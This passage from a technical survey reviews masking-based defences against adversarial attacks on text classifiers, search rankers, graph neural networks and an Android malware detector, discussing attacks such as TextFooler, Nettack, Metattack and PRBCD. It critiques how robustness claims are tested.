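Three of these defences have results for BERT on AG News under TextFooler with averaged scores, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Defence | Undefended, under attack (%) | Defended, under attack (%) | Defended, clean (%) |
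|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 5.6 | 47.3 | 91.3 |
| MaskPure, 30% masked | 16.5 | 53.5 | 95.6 |
| RSMI | 16.8 | 63.2 | 92.7 |

The attack on the undefended model was more effective in RanMASK's experiments than in the others, so the ranking may not hold under identical conditions. RanMASK is the only one of the three with a meaningful certificate in the setting shown.

### Mask-Defense: repairing the text

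*Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (McDermott, Yang and Mao, 2023) describes Mask-Defense, which repairs the text once instead of voting over many copies. It masks each word in turn and uses BERT to measure how improbable the actual word is in that position. It then replaces up to three of the most improbable words with BERT's predictions, provided that each new word is close enough in meaning to the old one. In the paper's example, TextFooler had changed "win over Cyprus" to "getting over Cyprus", and Mask-Defense replaced "getting" with "victory".

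They tested the method on texts that had already fooled a fine-tuned BERT. On AG News, it restored the correct class for 79.0% of texts altered by TextFooler and 68.8% of those altered by PWWS, another synonym attack. On Yelp, the figures were 75.6% and 65.7%. More than 98% of correctly classified clean texts stayed correct.

These attacks targeted the undefended model, which makes them easy to undo. TextFooler stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so its texts often lie just beyond the boundary between two classes, and a small repair can bring them back. McDermott and colleagues found that the texts they failed to repair were further from the boundary. On AG News, the classifier's average loss was 2.24 for TextFooler texts that stayed wrong and 1.28 for those they repaired. An attacker who knows about the repair could keep replacing words after the predicted class has changed.

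The attacker could also choose words that BERT finds probable, as BERT-Attack already does. Mask-Defense would then have trouble finding the words to repair. Mask-Defense also has another advantage against TextFooler, because both measure similarity with the same word vectors. It does not offer guaranteed protection for any text.

### RobustMask: protecting search rankings

An attacker may want to move a document up in a search engine's rankings. RobustMask, from December 2025, uses random masking to defend against this. It fine-tunes a ranking model to judge which of two masked documents is more relevant to a query. At test time, it scores many masked copies of each document and ranks documents by their average score.

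Masking barely lowers ranking quality on unaltered documents. The usual measure on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, counting only the top ten results. The ranking model scored 34.3% without masking, 34.0% with 30% of the words masked and 34.1% with 60% masked. CertDR, an earlier certified method based on synonyms, scored 31.9%.

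Liu and colleagues also tested several attacks that changed at most 5% of a document. The table shows each attack's percentage success rate against BERT's rankings. The paper's captions label the figures as defence success, but its discussion treats them as attack success, the only reading that makes sense. The developers used examples from PAT, an attack that inserts a short misleading phrase, for adversarial training.

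| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | RobustMask, 30% masked | 60% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | 92.9 | 57.1 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 11.9 |
| PRADA (word substitution) | 78.6 | 31.0 | 38.1 | 33.3 | 23.8 |
| PAT | 29.3 | 26.8 | 12.2 | 14.6 | 9.8 |

Heavy masking works best against all three attacks. Against word substitution, adversarial training did slightly better than RobustMask with 30% or 60% of the words masked.

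The certificate is much less convincing. Liu and colleagues report certifying over 20% of the top ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their content. By the same reasoning as for RanMASK, replacing $R$ of a document's $T$ words can raise its average score by at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is now the average score of the copies in which a replaced word is visible. A document therefore can't overtake another whose score is higher by more than $\beta\Delta$. But the paper's theorem also multiplies this limit by $1/\binom{T}{k}$, the probability of drawing one particular mask, which $\Delta$ already takes into account.

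A two-word document shows the error. Each copy keeps one word, and the attacker replaces one word so that the copy showing it rises in score from 0 to 1. The average score rises by 0.5, which matches the correct limit for $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, but the theorem's extra factor of one half reduces that limit to 0.25. MS MARCO passages average 58 words. For a passage of that length with six words visible, the extra factor is about 1 in 40 million, so almost any difference in score seems enough for a certificate.

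Even a corrected certificate would not cover keyword stuffing as Liu and colleagues did it. They inserted the query's words at the start of a document and cut the same length from the end, which moved all the remaining words to new positions.

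## How are graph models attacked, and how can tests overstate their robustness?

Most attacks on graph models add or delete edges, and changing a few percent of a graph's edges can badly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Many published defences looked strong because their developers tested them with attacks computed on a different model. When other researchers designed attacks against each specific defence, most of the apparent protection disappeared.

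### Nettack: one chosen node

Nettack tries to change the predicted class of a single target node. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, define its aim as follows. Let $v$ be the target, $c_0$ its original class, and $Z_{v,c}$ the probability that the model gives to class $c$. The attacker looks for altered edges $A'$ and features $X'$ that maximise

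$$\max_{c \neq c_0} \ln Z_{v,c} - \ln Z_{v,c_0}$$

The value is negative when $c_0$ has the highest probability and positive when another class is more probable. For example, if $c_0$ has a probability of 0.7 and the next class has 0.2, the value is $\ln(0.2/0.7) \approx -1.25$.

Trying every combination of changes is infeasible, so Nettack makes the most damaging single change at each step until the budget runs out. It chooses these changes using a substitute model, a GCN without its nonlinear functions. Each change adds or deletes an edge, or switches a feature on or off. Two rules keep the changes inconspicuous. The distribution of node degrees (numbers of neighbours) must stay almost the same, and a paper may gain a word only if that word tends to occur with words the paper already contains. Without the second rule, Nettack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks.

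Zügner and colleagues used their attack, Nettack, on 40 nodes in each of five random splits of Cora-ML, a citation graph similar to Cora. For each target, Nettack could make two more changes than the target had neighbours. A GCN trained on the altered graph classified 1% of the targets correctly, compared with 90% on the original graph. Accuracy was 67% when the attacker could alter only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself. Linking the target to random nodes of other classes reduced accuracy to only 61%, so most of the drop to 1% came from how Nettack chose its changes.

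### Metattack: poisoning the whole graph

Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, alters edges before training in order to lower accuracy on all the test nodes. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the victim's model. The problem has two levels:

$$\max_{\hat A}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\bigl(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A)\bigr) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\bigl(f_\theta(\hat A)\bigr)$$

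The victim picks the weights $\theta^*$ that work best on the poisoned graph $\hat A$, and the attacker wants even those weights to perform badly. Metattack trains a substitute model for 100 steps, then differentiates its final loss through every training step. The resulting meta-gradient estimates how the loss would respond to each possible edge change. Metattack makes the one change estimated to raise the loss most, retrains the substitute, and repeats. The attacker lacks the test labels, so the most effective version uses the substitute's predictions instead.

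Changing 5% of the edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 75.5% on Cora-ML and from 93.6% to 77.5% on a network of political blogs. On CiteSeer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignored the edges.

### PRBCD and LRBCD: gradient attacks that scale

The ogbn-arxiv graph has about 14 billion pairs of nodes, each of which an attacker could connect or disconnect. Computing a gradient for all of them at once takes too much memory. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced projected randomised block coordinate descent (PRBCD), which handles a random block of pairs at a time:

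1. Draw a block of node pairs, for instance a million, and give each pair a probability of being flipped. A flip adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one.
2. Adjust the probabilities in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.
3. If they add up to more than the budget, move them to the nearest permitted values. With a budget of 2 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, this subtracts about 0.13 from each.
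4. Keep the most promising pairs, replace the rest with new random ones, and continue.
5. Draw several sets of flips from the final probabilities and use the most damaging set within the budget.

PRBCD can take its gradients from the defended model itself, so it is an adaptive attack on any defence with usable gradients. It is normally used for evasion, but *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines it with meta-gradients to poison large graphs. A greedy variant, GRBCD, directly flips the node pairs with the largest gradients.

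PRBCD limits only the total number of changes, so it may make many of them at one node. LRBCD, its locally limited form, adds a separate limit for every node. In the earlier example, a node with four true neighbours needed five false ones to change its apparent class. If the attacker may change at most half as many edges as a node already has, this node can gain only two false neighbours.

### Injected nodes and altered features

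In a node injection attack, the attacker creates new nodes, chooses their features and links them to existing ones. The budget limits the number of new nodes and usually the number of edges each may have. On a social network, this means registering fake accounts, which is easier than changing other people's friendships. As in the other attacks, the aim is to raise the loss on one node or on the whole test set.

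Attackers can also leave the graph's structure alone and alter only features. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive the best such attack for a GCN without nonlinear functions. If node $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, its features should change by

$$\Delta x_i \propto \sqrt{d_i + 1}\; w_1$$

where $w_1$ is the feature direction that the model's weights amplify most. A node with 15 neighbours therefore receives twice as large a change as a node with three. The attack needs no gradients, ran up to 70 times as fast as Nettack and beat it in all 20 comparisons on chosen nodes in Cora and CiteSeer. The proof assumes that features can take any value, so for word indicators, which are either 0 or 1, the attack is only an approximation of the best one.

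Mafi and colleagues also use the formula for adversarial training and report that this recovers much of the accuracy lost to their attack. Because the defence was trained against that attack, a different attack would be a better test.

### What a 25% edge budget means

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of Cora-ML with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. A budget of 25% of the edges allows 1,267 changes. Each change affects two nodes, so this averages about one change per node in a graph where the average node has four neighbours.

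Attackers don't spread their changes evenly, however. In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all of Metattack's roughly 182 changes to CiteSeer at a budget of 5% involved a labelled node, although only a tenth of the nodes had labels. They trace this to the substitute model, which learns only from labelled nodes. An attack based on PGD, which doesn't follow the training process, made about two thirds of its changes between unlabelled nodes. If the same pattern held at a budget of 25%, Metattack would make about 917 changes around 211 labelled nodes, or more than four for each. The average node in CiteSeer has only 3.5 neighbours, so this budget could overwhelm the evidence that the model learns from.

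Attack budgets given as a percentage of edges can also mislead when papers count edges differently. Zügner and Günnemann's version of Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so a 25% budget would allow 1,995 changes. Some papers list every edge twice, once in each direction, so 25% of the listed number is double the real budget.

### Why attackers link unlike nodes

Because of message passing, linking a node to a very different one pulls its representation away from its class, while linking it to a similar one changes little. Deleting edges offers fewer opportunities, since the smaller Cora-ML graph has 5,069 edges to delete but about 3.1 million missing ones to add. A node that loses its neighbours also still has its own features. On Cora-ML, 81% of Metattack's changes were insertions, and 71% of all changes were new edges between nodes of different classes.

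Linking different classes doesn't explain all of the damage, though. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with a baseline that used every node's true label to randomly add edges between classes or delete edges within them. With changes equal to 5% of the edges, the baseline lowered the GCN's accuracy only to 82.0%, while Metattack lowered it to 75.5%. About 88% of Metattack's insertions joined different classes, close to the maximum of 86% expected from choosing pairs at random in a graph with seven classes. The damage also depends on which nodes the attacker connects, but Zügner and Günnemann found no clear pattern in Metattack's choices beyond a slight preference for distant nodes with few neighbours.

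Some defences simply remove edges between dissimilar nodes. An attacker who knows this rule can choose harmful edges that the defence will keep.

### Seven defences attacked again

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, each usually the most cited in its category. They first attacked each defence with edge changes computed on an undefended GCN, the usual practice at the time, and then with attacks designed for that defence.

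| Defence | How it works | How the adaptive attack got around it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common | Used only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version | Linked nodes with many neighbours, whose edges survive the simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph while training the classifier | Computed changes on several copies trained with different random seeds |
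| GNNGuard | Gives edges between dissimilar nodes less weight | Linked nodes with similar features and deleted more edges |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight | Followed the model's own gradients |
| GRAND | Hides the features of random nodes in training and rewards consistent predictions | Started from changes that had worked against ProGNN |
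| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a softened median | Relaxed the median so that every possible edge had a gradient |

For attacks on the whole test set, they summarised robustness as the area between the curve of accuracy against budget and the accuracy of a classifier that ignores edges. Suppose that classifier scores 60% and a defended model starts at 80%. If the model's accuracy falls in a straight line to 60% at a budget of 10%, the area is $\tfrac12 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.010$. If a better attack brings it to 60% in a straight line at a budget of 6%, the area is 0.006, which is 40% less.

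The adaptive attacks reduced the measured robustness by that much on average. Almost half of the defences were less robust than the plain GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. SVD-GCN did worst. Its accuracy fell to 24% and 9% in the two tests on the whole of Cora-ML, with at most 5% of the edges changed. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings. GRAND, the closest of the seven defences to masked training, did better on CiteSeer than on Cora-ML.

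Mujkanovic and colleagues were fairly generous to the defences. Many did poorly with their developers' settings, so the team tuned each one to resist the attacks better while keeping its clean accuracy. Three of the team, Geisler, Günnemann and Bojchevski, had a stake in the result for Soft-Median-GDC, which they had helped to develop. They had already tested it with adaptive attacks, but the new attacks lowered their estimate of its robustness further. The developers of SVD-GCN had also tried an adaptive attack, but it weakened the defence much less than the new ones did.

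Real attackers seldom know a model completely, so Mujkanovic and colleagues also regard transfer attacks, which are computed against one model and used on another, as relevant to security. These can be much stronger than the transfer attacks developers had used. Changes computed against ProGNN often worked on other defences, so the team published its altered graphs as a minimum test. A defence that fails the test is weak, but passing is little evidence of robustness, since SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the set had left out the graphs made to attack it. The study doesn't cover adversarial training, partly because adaptive poisoning attacks on it require so much computation.

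### Contrastive learning on graphs

Developers of label-free methods for graphs have often claimed robustness on even weaker evidence, such as tolerance of random noise. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested contrastive methods with adaptive evasion attacks. They attacked each frozen encoder together with a linear classifier on its output, changing up to 5% of the edges. They averaged results over 15 training runs and compared the methods with two GNNs trained on labels, GCN, which averages neighbours' features, and GIN, which adds them up.

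The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the most damaging attack on three collections of graphs, one of molecules (NCI1) and two of proteins. The relative loss is in brackets.

| Model | PROTEINS | NCI1 | DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (labels) | 74.0 → 68.0 (8%) | 74.7 → 33.9 (55%) | 70.0 → 8.6 (88%) |
| GIN (labels) | 66.0 → 46.1 (30%) | 76.0 → 38.7 (49%) | 63.4 → 16.2 (75%) |
| InfoGraph (contrastive) | 63.9 → 31.5 (51%) | 66.9 → 14.7 (78%) | 64.8 → 20.1 (69%) |
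| GraphCL (contrastive) | 65.9 → 40.3 (39%) | 73.1 → 32.2 (56%) | 68.9 → 15.7 (75%) |
| AD-GCL (contrastive) | 73.7 → 26.3 (64%) | 71.8 → 14.4 (80%) | 76.7 → 29.2 (62%) |

Averaged over the three collections, InfoGraph's relative loss was 16 percentage points larger than the GCN's, GraphCL's was 7 points larger and AD-GCL's was 19 points larger. On DD, however, the GCN lost the most. Architecture accounts for part of the gap. On PROTEINS and NCI1, where GIN had the same depth and width as GraphCL, GraphCL's loss was only 7 to 9 points larger than GIN's.

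AD-GCL's result is the most relevant to masking because the method trains on views of each graph with some edges deleted. A second network chooses the deletions to make each view as different as possible from the original graph. Even training on these adversarial deletions didn't make the encoder robust to an attacker who could also add edges.

Testing with random noise alone would have made AD-GCL look much more robust than the GCN. When Guerranti and colleagues flipped edges at random on DD, AD-GCL's accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.2%, while the GCN's fell from 70.0% to 60.3%. Attacks that use the model's gradients can also be weak. On NCI1, ordinary PGD left GIN's accuracy at 71.6%, while random flips left it at 54.5% and PRBCD at 38.7%.

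Results for classifying single nodes were mixed. On Cora, GraphCL and GCA lost 24% and 22% of their accuracy, about the same as the GCN's 24%, but DGI lost only 9%. DGI also did best on CiteSeer and PubMed. Guerranti and colleagues suggest that DGI may be more robust because it learns to tell the real graph from a corrupted copy, but they haven't tested this. DGI's encoder also had one layer while the GCN had two, and having fewer layers limits how far the influence of a false edge can spread. But GraphCL's encoder had one layer too, so depth can't fully explain DGI's robustness.

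The paper's figures for ogbn-arxiv conflict. The summary gives relative losses of 83% for the GCN and 73% for GraphCL, while the detailed results give 27% and 42%, which makes GraphCL's loss the larger one. DGI's loss is 11% in both.

### Reading a result for a masked model

Five questions help to judge a claim that masking makes a graph model robust:

1. Did the attacker target the defended model? Nettack and Metattack normally compute their changes on a simplified GCN, and studies such as *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still use them. For a masked model, an adaptive attack should use the gradients of its own encoder and classifier, and of the reconstruction step if the model repairs its input.

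2. Did the attack come before or after training? Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges with Metattack. A GCN trained on the clean graph scored 83% on the altered one, only two points below its clean accuracy, but a GCN trained on the altered graph scored 40%. Metattack is therefore a weak test of evasion, and a high score against it may say nothing about the defence.

3. Did someone choose the changes to cause errors? Random edge flips and shuffled features, like those in the RARE experiment, measure tolerance of noise.

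4. Had the defence already processed the clean test graph? In the standard citation benchmarks, the training graph includes the test nodes and all their edges, without their labels. In an evasion test on such a graph, a program could store the clean edges during training and ignore the attacked ones. It would appear perfectly robust but couldn't protect any node that arrived later. A fairer test keeps the test nodes out of the training graph. Under poisoning, conversely, a defence that needs a clean graph to train on has an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

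5. How large and varied were the datasets? Most defences in the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues were too slow for graphs much larger than Cora-ML and CiteSeer, and their ranking changed even between those two. The team also tested one filter on ogbn-arxiv, a version of Jaccard-GCN for continuous features. It helped against a transferred attack, but under an adaptive PRBCD attack it did slightly worse than no defence. For attacks on single nodes, the number of targets matters as well. With 40 targets, as in each of Nettack's splits, one node shifts the result by 2.5 points.

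## Do masked graph models classify better on attacked graphs?

GraphMAE often classifies nodes in a graph with poisoned edges better than a GCN trained on labels, but so do contrastive models that don't use reconstruction. Researchers have made GraphMAE more accurate under attack by adding other components to masked training, and the most effective of these is contrastive. The strongest attack on a masked model was against a malware detector, where an attacker with access to the detector's gradients succeeded about a third of the time.

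### GraphMAE on poisoned citation graphs

*Adversarial Contrastive Graph Masked AutoEncoder Against Graph Structure and Feature Dual Attacks* (Shen, Shen and Pan, 2025) compares plain GraphMAE with other methods on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The researchers used Metattack to change 25% of the edges, then trained every model and measured its accuracy on the altered graph, so this is a poisoning test. In a second condition they added random noise to the node features, and in a third they did both.

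Every method used a two-layer GCN as its encoder. For the label-free methods, a logistic regression classifier then learned from the encoder's output, using labels for 10% of the nodes. GRACE is contrastive, like DGI, and compares two views of the graph, each with some edges deleted and some features hidden. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Graph and condition | GCN (labels) | GRACE | DGI | GraphMAE |
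|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, clean | 82.2 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| Cora, Metattack | 66.4 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 72.9 |
| Cora, feature noise | 62.6 | 73.4 | 60.0 | 71.7 |
| Cora, both | 58.1 | 62.3 | 59.1 | 65.7 |
| CiteSeer, clean | 72.7 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| CiteSeer, Metattack | 62.9 | 64.1 | 72.4 | 69.6 |
| CiteSeer, feature noise | 66.4 | 65.0 | 56.7 | 61.1 |
| CiteSeer, both | 60.1 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
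| PubMed, clean | 86.3 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| PubMed, Metattack | 74.6 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| PubMed, feature noise | 68.5 | 66.2 | 55.0 | 71.3 |
| PubMed, both | 62.6 | 61.9 | 54.5 | 62.2 |

Under Metattack, GraphMAE was 6.5 points more accurate than the GCN on Cora and 6.7 points more accurate on CiteSeer. On PubMed it was 1.3 points less accurate, and both models lost 11.8 points from their clean accuracy. GraphMAE was more accurate than the GCN in five of the nine attacked conditions.

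GraphMAE did not clearly beat the contrastive methods. GRACE matched it on Cora, and DGI beat it on CiteSeer and PubMed. Under Metattack, average accuracy over the three graphs was 72.3% for DGI, 71.9% for GraphMAE, 69.9% for GRACE and 67.9% for the GCN. If masked reconstruction gave special protection against false edges, GraphMAE should have beaten DGI, which reconstructs nothing.

### Why label-free training may look robust

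All three label-free methods (GraphMAE, GRACE and DGI) beat the GCN on Cora and CiteSeer, possibly because of how the attack works. Metattack's substitute model is a GCN trained on labels, and Yoon and colleagues found that nearly all of the attack's changes to CiteSeer involved labelled nodes. The supervised GCN learns all its weights from those nodes, so it most resembles the substitute. The label-free methods train their encoders on the whole graph without labels, and the damage around labelled nodes affects them mainly through the small classifier at the end.

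The attack therefore suits only one of the four models compared in the table. DGI's result on CiteSeer is consistent with this, since it lost only 0.8 points after Metattack changed a quarter of the edges. DGI was also among the more robust methods when Guerranti and colleagues attacked it adaptively, so some of its resistance may be real, but there is no such adaptive test of GraphMAE.

The attack was also fairly mild. In Zügner and Günnemann's own experiment, the same percentage of edge changes left a poisoned GCN with 40% accuracy on Cora-ML, compared with 66% on Cora here. The experiments used different graphs and labels, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a stronger attack was possible.

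An adaptive poisoning attack on GraphMAE would have to follow its masked pretraining and average over many random masks, which takes much more computation than attacking a simplified GCN. An evasion test, with PRBCD attacking the frozen encoder and its classifier, would need less computation.

### The feature attack is random noise

Shen and colleagues motivate their feature attack with financial networks, where a fraudster might manipulate a transaction history or a credit score, but they tested random noise that was not chosen to cause errors. They added an independent random number from the standard normal distribution to every feature of an affected node, at a rate of 50%, which presumably means half of the nodes.

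The noise is also large. A paper in Cora has 1,433 word indicators, so the noise vector has a typical length of $\sqrt{1433} \approx 38$, while a paper that contained 100 of those words would have a feature vector of length 10. The noise hides the words, so the model has to work out the paper's topic mostly from its neighbours. A fraudster, by contrast, would change a few features just enough to resemble an honest customer.

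Masked reconstruction should handle random noise better than other kinds of damage, because storing the noise doesn't help the encoder with reconstruction. The results only partly support this. With noisy features, GraphMAE was 9.2 points more accurate than the GCN on Cora and 2.8 points more accurate on PubMed, but 5.3 points less accurate on CiteSeer.

DGI had the lowest accuracy of the four on every graph with noisy features, and it lost 30 points on PubMed. It averaged 57.2%, while GRACE and GraphMAE averaged 68.2% and 68.0%. GRACE and GraphMAE both hide features during training and DGI does not, so training with missing features may explain their higher accuracy, with or without reconstruction. Three methods that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this.

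### Random damage to other masked encoders

*Preserving Geometric Integrity in Graph Prompting via Measure-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026) reports a similar test on encoders pretrained with GraphMAE, GraphMAE2 or MaskGAE. It adapts the encoders by prompting, which learns a small addition to a pretrained model instead of retraining it. The experiments used one, three or five labelled examples per class and damaged the graph by adding edges between classes, deleting edges or hiding features.

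Wisconsin is a graph of links between university web pages. With a MaskGAE encoder and five examples per class, doubling the number of edges by adding false ones lowered accuracy only from 78.9% to 76.9%. Deleting 80% of the original edges lowered it even less, to 78.7%. The classifier hardly needs the real edges, most of which join pages of different types, so it can probably ignore false ones too.

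PubMed is more informative because its edges matter. With GraphMAE and five examples per class, accuracy fell from 69.5% to 63.6% when 80% of the edges were missing, and to 63.0% when 80% of the features were hidden. Losses of about six points are modest for so much damage, but GraphMAE is trained with hidden features, and both conditions only remove information. When the experiments added edges, they joined random pairs of nodes from different classes, which did much less harm than Metattack in Zügner and Günnemann's comparison. The prompting method that the experiments were meant to evaluate may also have limited the losses.

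### ACGMAE: GraphMAE with three additions

Shen and colleagues proposed a model of their own, ACGMAE, which keeps GraphMAE's masked reconstruction and adds three terms to the loss:

$$L = L_F + \lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 L_E + \lambda_3 L_C$$

$L_F$ is GraphMAE's scaled cosine error on the masked nodes. The other terms are for adversarial masks, edge reconstruction and contrastive learning, and the $\lambda$s are their weights.

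#### Adversarial masks

GraphMAE chooses what to hide at random. ACGMAE also hides the features whose removal would most increase the reconstruction error. To find them, it computes the gradient of that error with respect to each input feature. Changing a 1 with gradient $g$ to a 0 changes the error by about $-g$, so ACGMAE deletes the 1s with the most negative gradients. For example, deleting a feature with a gradient of $-0.3$ raises the error by about 0.3. A budget limits the number of deletions, and the model must reconstruct the original features from what remains.

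This brings training closer to worst-case damage, but the adversary can only delete words. ACGMAE never trains on papers containing false words or on noise like that used in the test.

#### Edge reconstruction

The edge term compares the adjacency matrix with an estimate $\hat A$ that the model computes from dot products of node representations:

$$L_E = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(\hat A_{ij} - A_{ij}\right)^2$$

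where $N$ is the number of nodes. Unlike MaskGAE, ACGMAE does not hide the edges that it reconstructs, so this term resembles the graph autoencoders of 2016. On a poisoned graph, $A$ also contains the attacker's edges, and the term rewards the encoder for reproducing them.

#### A second graph to compare with

For the contrastive part, ACGMAE ignores the given edges and builds a new graph that links each node to the 10 to 30 others with the most similar features. The same encoder processes both graphs, producing a representation $h_i$ of node $i$ from the attacked graph and $z_i$ from the similarity graph. Training makes $h_i$ and $z_i$ more similar. Metattack changes only edges, so it does not affect the similarity graph.

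ACGMAE also pulls a node towards its neighbours in the attacked graph, but gives less weight to neighbours that look wrong. The matching part of the loss for node $i$ is

$$P_i = e^{s(h_i,z_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j} S_{ij}\, e^{s(h_i,h_j)/\tau}$$

where $s$ measures similarity, $\tau$ is the constant that controls sharpness, and $j$ runs over the node's neighbours. The loss falls as $P_i$ grows relative to the same kind of terms for unrelated nodes. The weight $S_{ij}$ estimates whether an edge is genuine. To compute it, the program sorts the representations into clusters, works out how probable it is that each node belongs to each cluster, and takes the cosine similarity of the two nodes' probabilities.

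Suppose a node belongs to the first of two clusters with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. A neighbour with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 receives a weight of 0.99, while one with 0.1 and 0.9 receives 0.22, so a false edge to the second neighbour has much less influence on the loss.

The weights work only if the attack has partly failed. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* that an attack makes the two ends of an altered edge more similar in the representations a model learns from the graph, so those representations are often a poor guide to which edges are false. ACGMAE would give a high weight to a false edge that had already pulled a node into the wrong cluster.

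After training, the encoder runs once over the attacked graph, which still contains the false edges. The similarity graph and the weights affect only what the encoder learns during training.

### How ACGMAE performed

Under Metattack, ACGMAE scored 81.5% on Cora, 74.7% on CiteSeer and 75.5% on PubMed. Shen and colleagues compared it with four methods designed to resist attacks, as well as the four plain ones:

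- DGI-Jaccard applies Jaccard-GCN's edge filter before running DGI.
- STABLE repairs the graph using representations that it learns without labels.
- ARIEL adds adversarial training to contrastive learning.
- SP-AGCL is also contrastive and adversarial, and tries to preserve the similarity of node features.

ACGMAE had a substantial lead under Metattack only on Cora, where the next best method, STABLE, reached 77.4%. On CiteSeer, SP-AGCL did marginally better than ACGMAE, at 74.8%, and on PubMed, plain DGI tied with ACGMAE at 75.5%.

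ACGMAE's advantage was clearer when edges and features were both corrupted. It scored 74.6% on Cora, 72.6% on CiteSeer and 65.7% on PubMed, which is 8.8, 3.2 and 2.9 points above the best alternative. On Cora, the best alternative was plain GraphMAE, which beat all four methods designed for robustness. STABLE dropped from 77.4% to 48.1% once the features were noisy as well. Many defences against false edges assume that node features are clean, and Shen and colleagues attribute such failures to that assumption.

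They also used Nettack on chosen nodes, with up to five changes per node, and varied feature noise from 0 to 75%. ACGMAE did best in most of these cases too. The difference was larger still when they grouped nodes without labels, after Metattack at 15% and feature noise. ACGMAE scored 48.1 on Cora and GraphMAE scored 20.8, where 100 means that the groups match the true classes perfectly. On CiteSeer the scores were 41.0 and 11.5.

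Two features of the experiment favour ACGMAE. Its developers tried several values for each of eight settings, while the other methods used default settings. Neither Metattack nor Nettack targeted ACGMAE. An attacker who knew about the similarity graph could link nodes that have similar features but belong to different classes, and these edges would look plausible in both graphs. Attacks of this kind evaded Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard in the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues.

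### What each addition contributed

Shen and colleagues started from GraphMAE's scores and switched on one component at a time. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Cora, Metattack | Cora, noise | Cora, both | CiteSeer, Metattack | CiteSeer, noise | CiteSeer, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMAE | 72.9 | 71.7 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 61.1 | 59.9 |
| Adding adversarial masks | 75.8 | 72.5 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
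| Adding edge reconstruction | 76.2 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Adding contrastive learning | 81.5 | 81.0 | 74.6 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 72.6 |

Across the six columns, adversarial masks added an average of 3.1 points, edge reconstruction 1.0 and contrastive learning 5.1. More than half of the improvement over GraphMAE therefore came from contrastive learning, which involves no further masking and no reconstruction. A separate test of the weights supports this, since giving the contrastive term more weight clearly raised accuracy, while giving the adversarial masks more weight lowered it slightly.

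Adversarial masks may still explain some of the improvement. They helped in every column, and the 2.9-point gain on Cora under Metattack came from training on damaged features, even though the attack had altered only edges. A model that relies less on any single word may also cope better when a node's neighbours supply misleading ones.

The table doesn't show how much ordinary masking contributes, because every row includes it. Measuring that would require another row with the similarity graph and the contrastive loss but no masked reconstruction. The closest comparison in the experiment is SP-AGCL, a contrastive method that uses feature similarity. Under Metattack, it matches ACGMAE on CiteSeer and trails it by five points on Cora. Masked reconstruction may therefore help on Cora, but the two methods differ in too many details to be sure.

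### MaskDroid: masked training against disguised malware

Unlike citation graphs, Android malware detectors face real attackers, because people who write malicious apps want to avoid detection. In *MASKDROID*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2024) applied masked reconstruction to malware detection. Their detector, MaskDroid, classifies whole graphs rather than nodes. The attacks on it are evasion attacks, since they alter an app after the detector has been trained.

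MaskDroid represents each app as a function-call graph, where nodes are functions and an edge means one function calls another. It keeps only the calls that access sensitive parts of the phone, such as its network address, and everything within two steps of them. Each node's features are its instruction type and the permissions it needs.

An attacker has to keep the harmful code working, so a disguised app usually contains the same code plus additions meant to confuse the detector. Zheng and colleagues argue that a model able to reconstruct an app from a fifth of its nodes must have learned how the parts of a program fit together, and should still recognise the harmful code. But MaskDroid's masks hide only node features and leave all the edges in place, so the model never trains on a graph with extra edges.

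#### Two losses at once

MaskDroid follows GraphMAE's steps, with 80% of the nodes masked and an exponent of 2 in the scaled cosine error. But this is not pretraining. The same encoder learns to classify apps at the same time, from labels, with the total loss

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{cl}}$$

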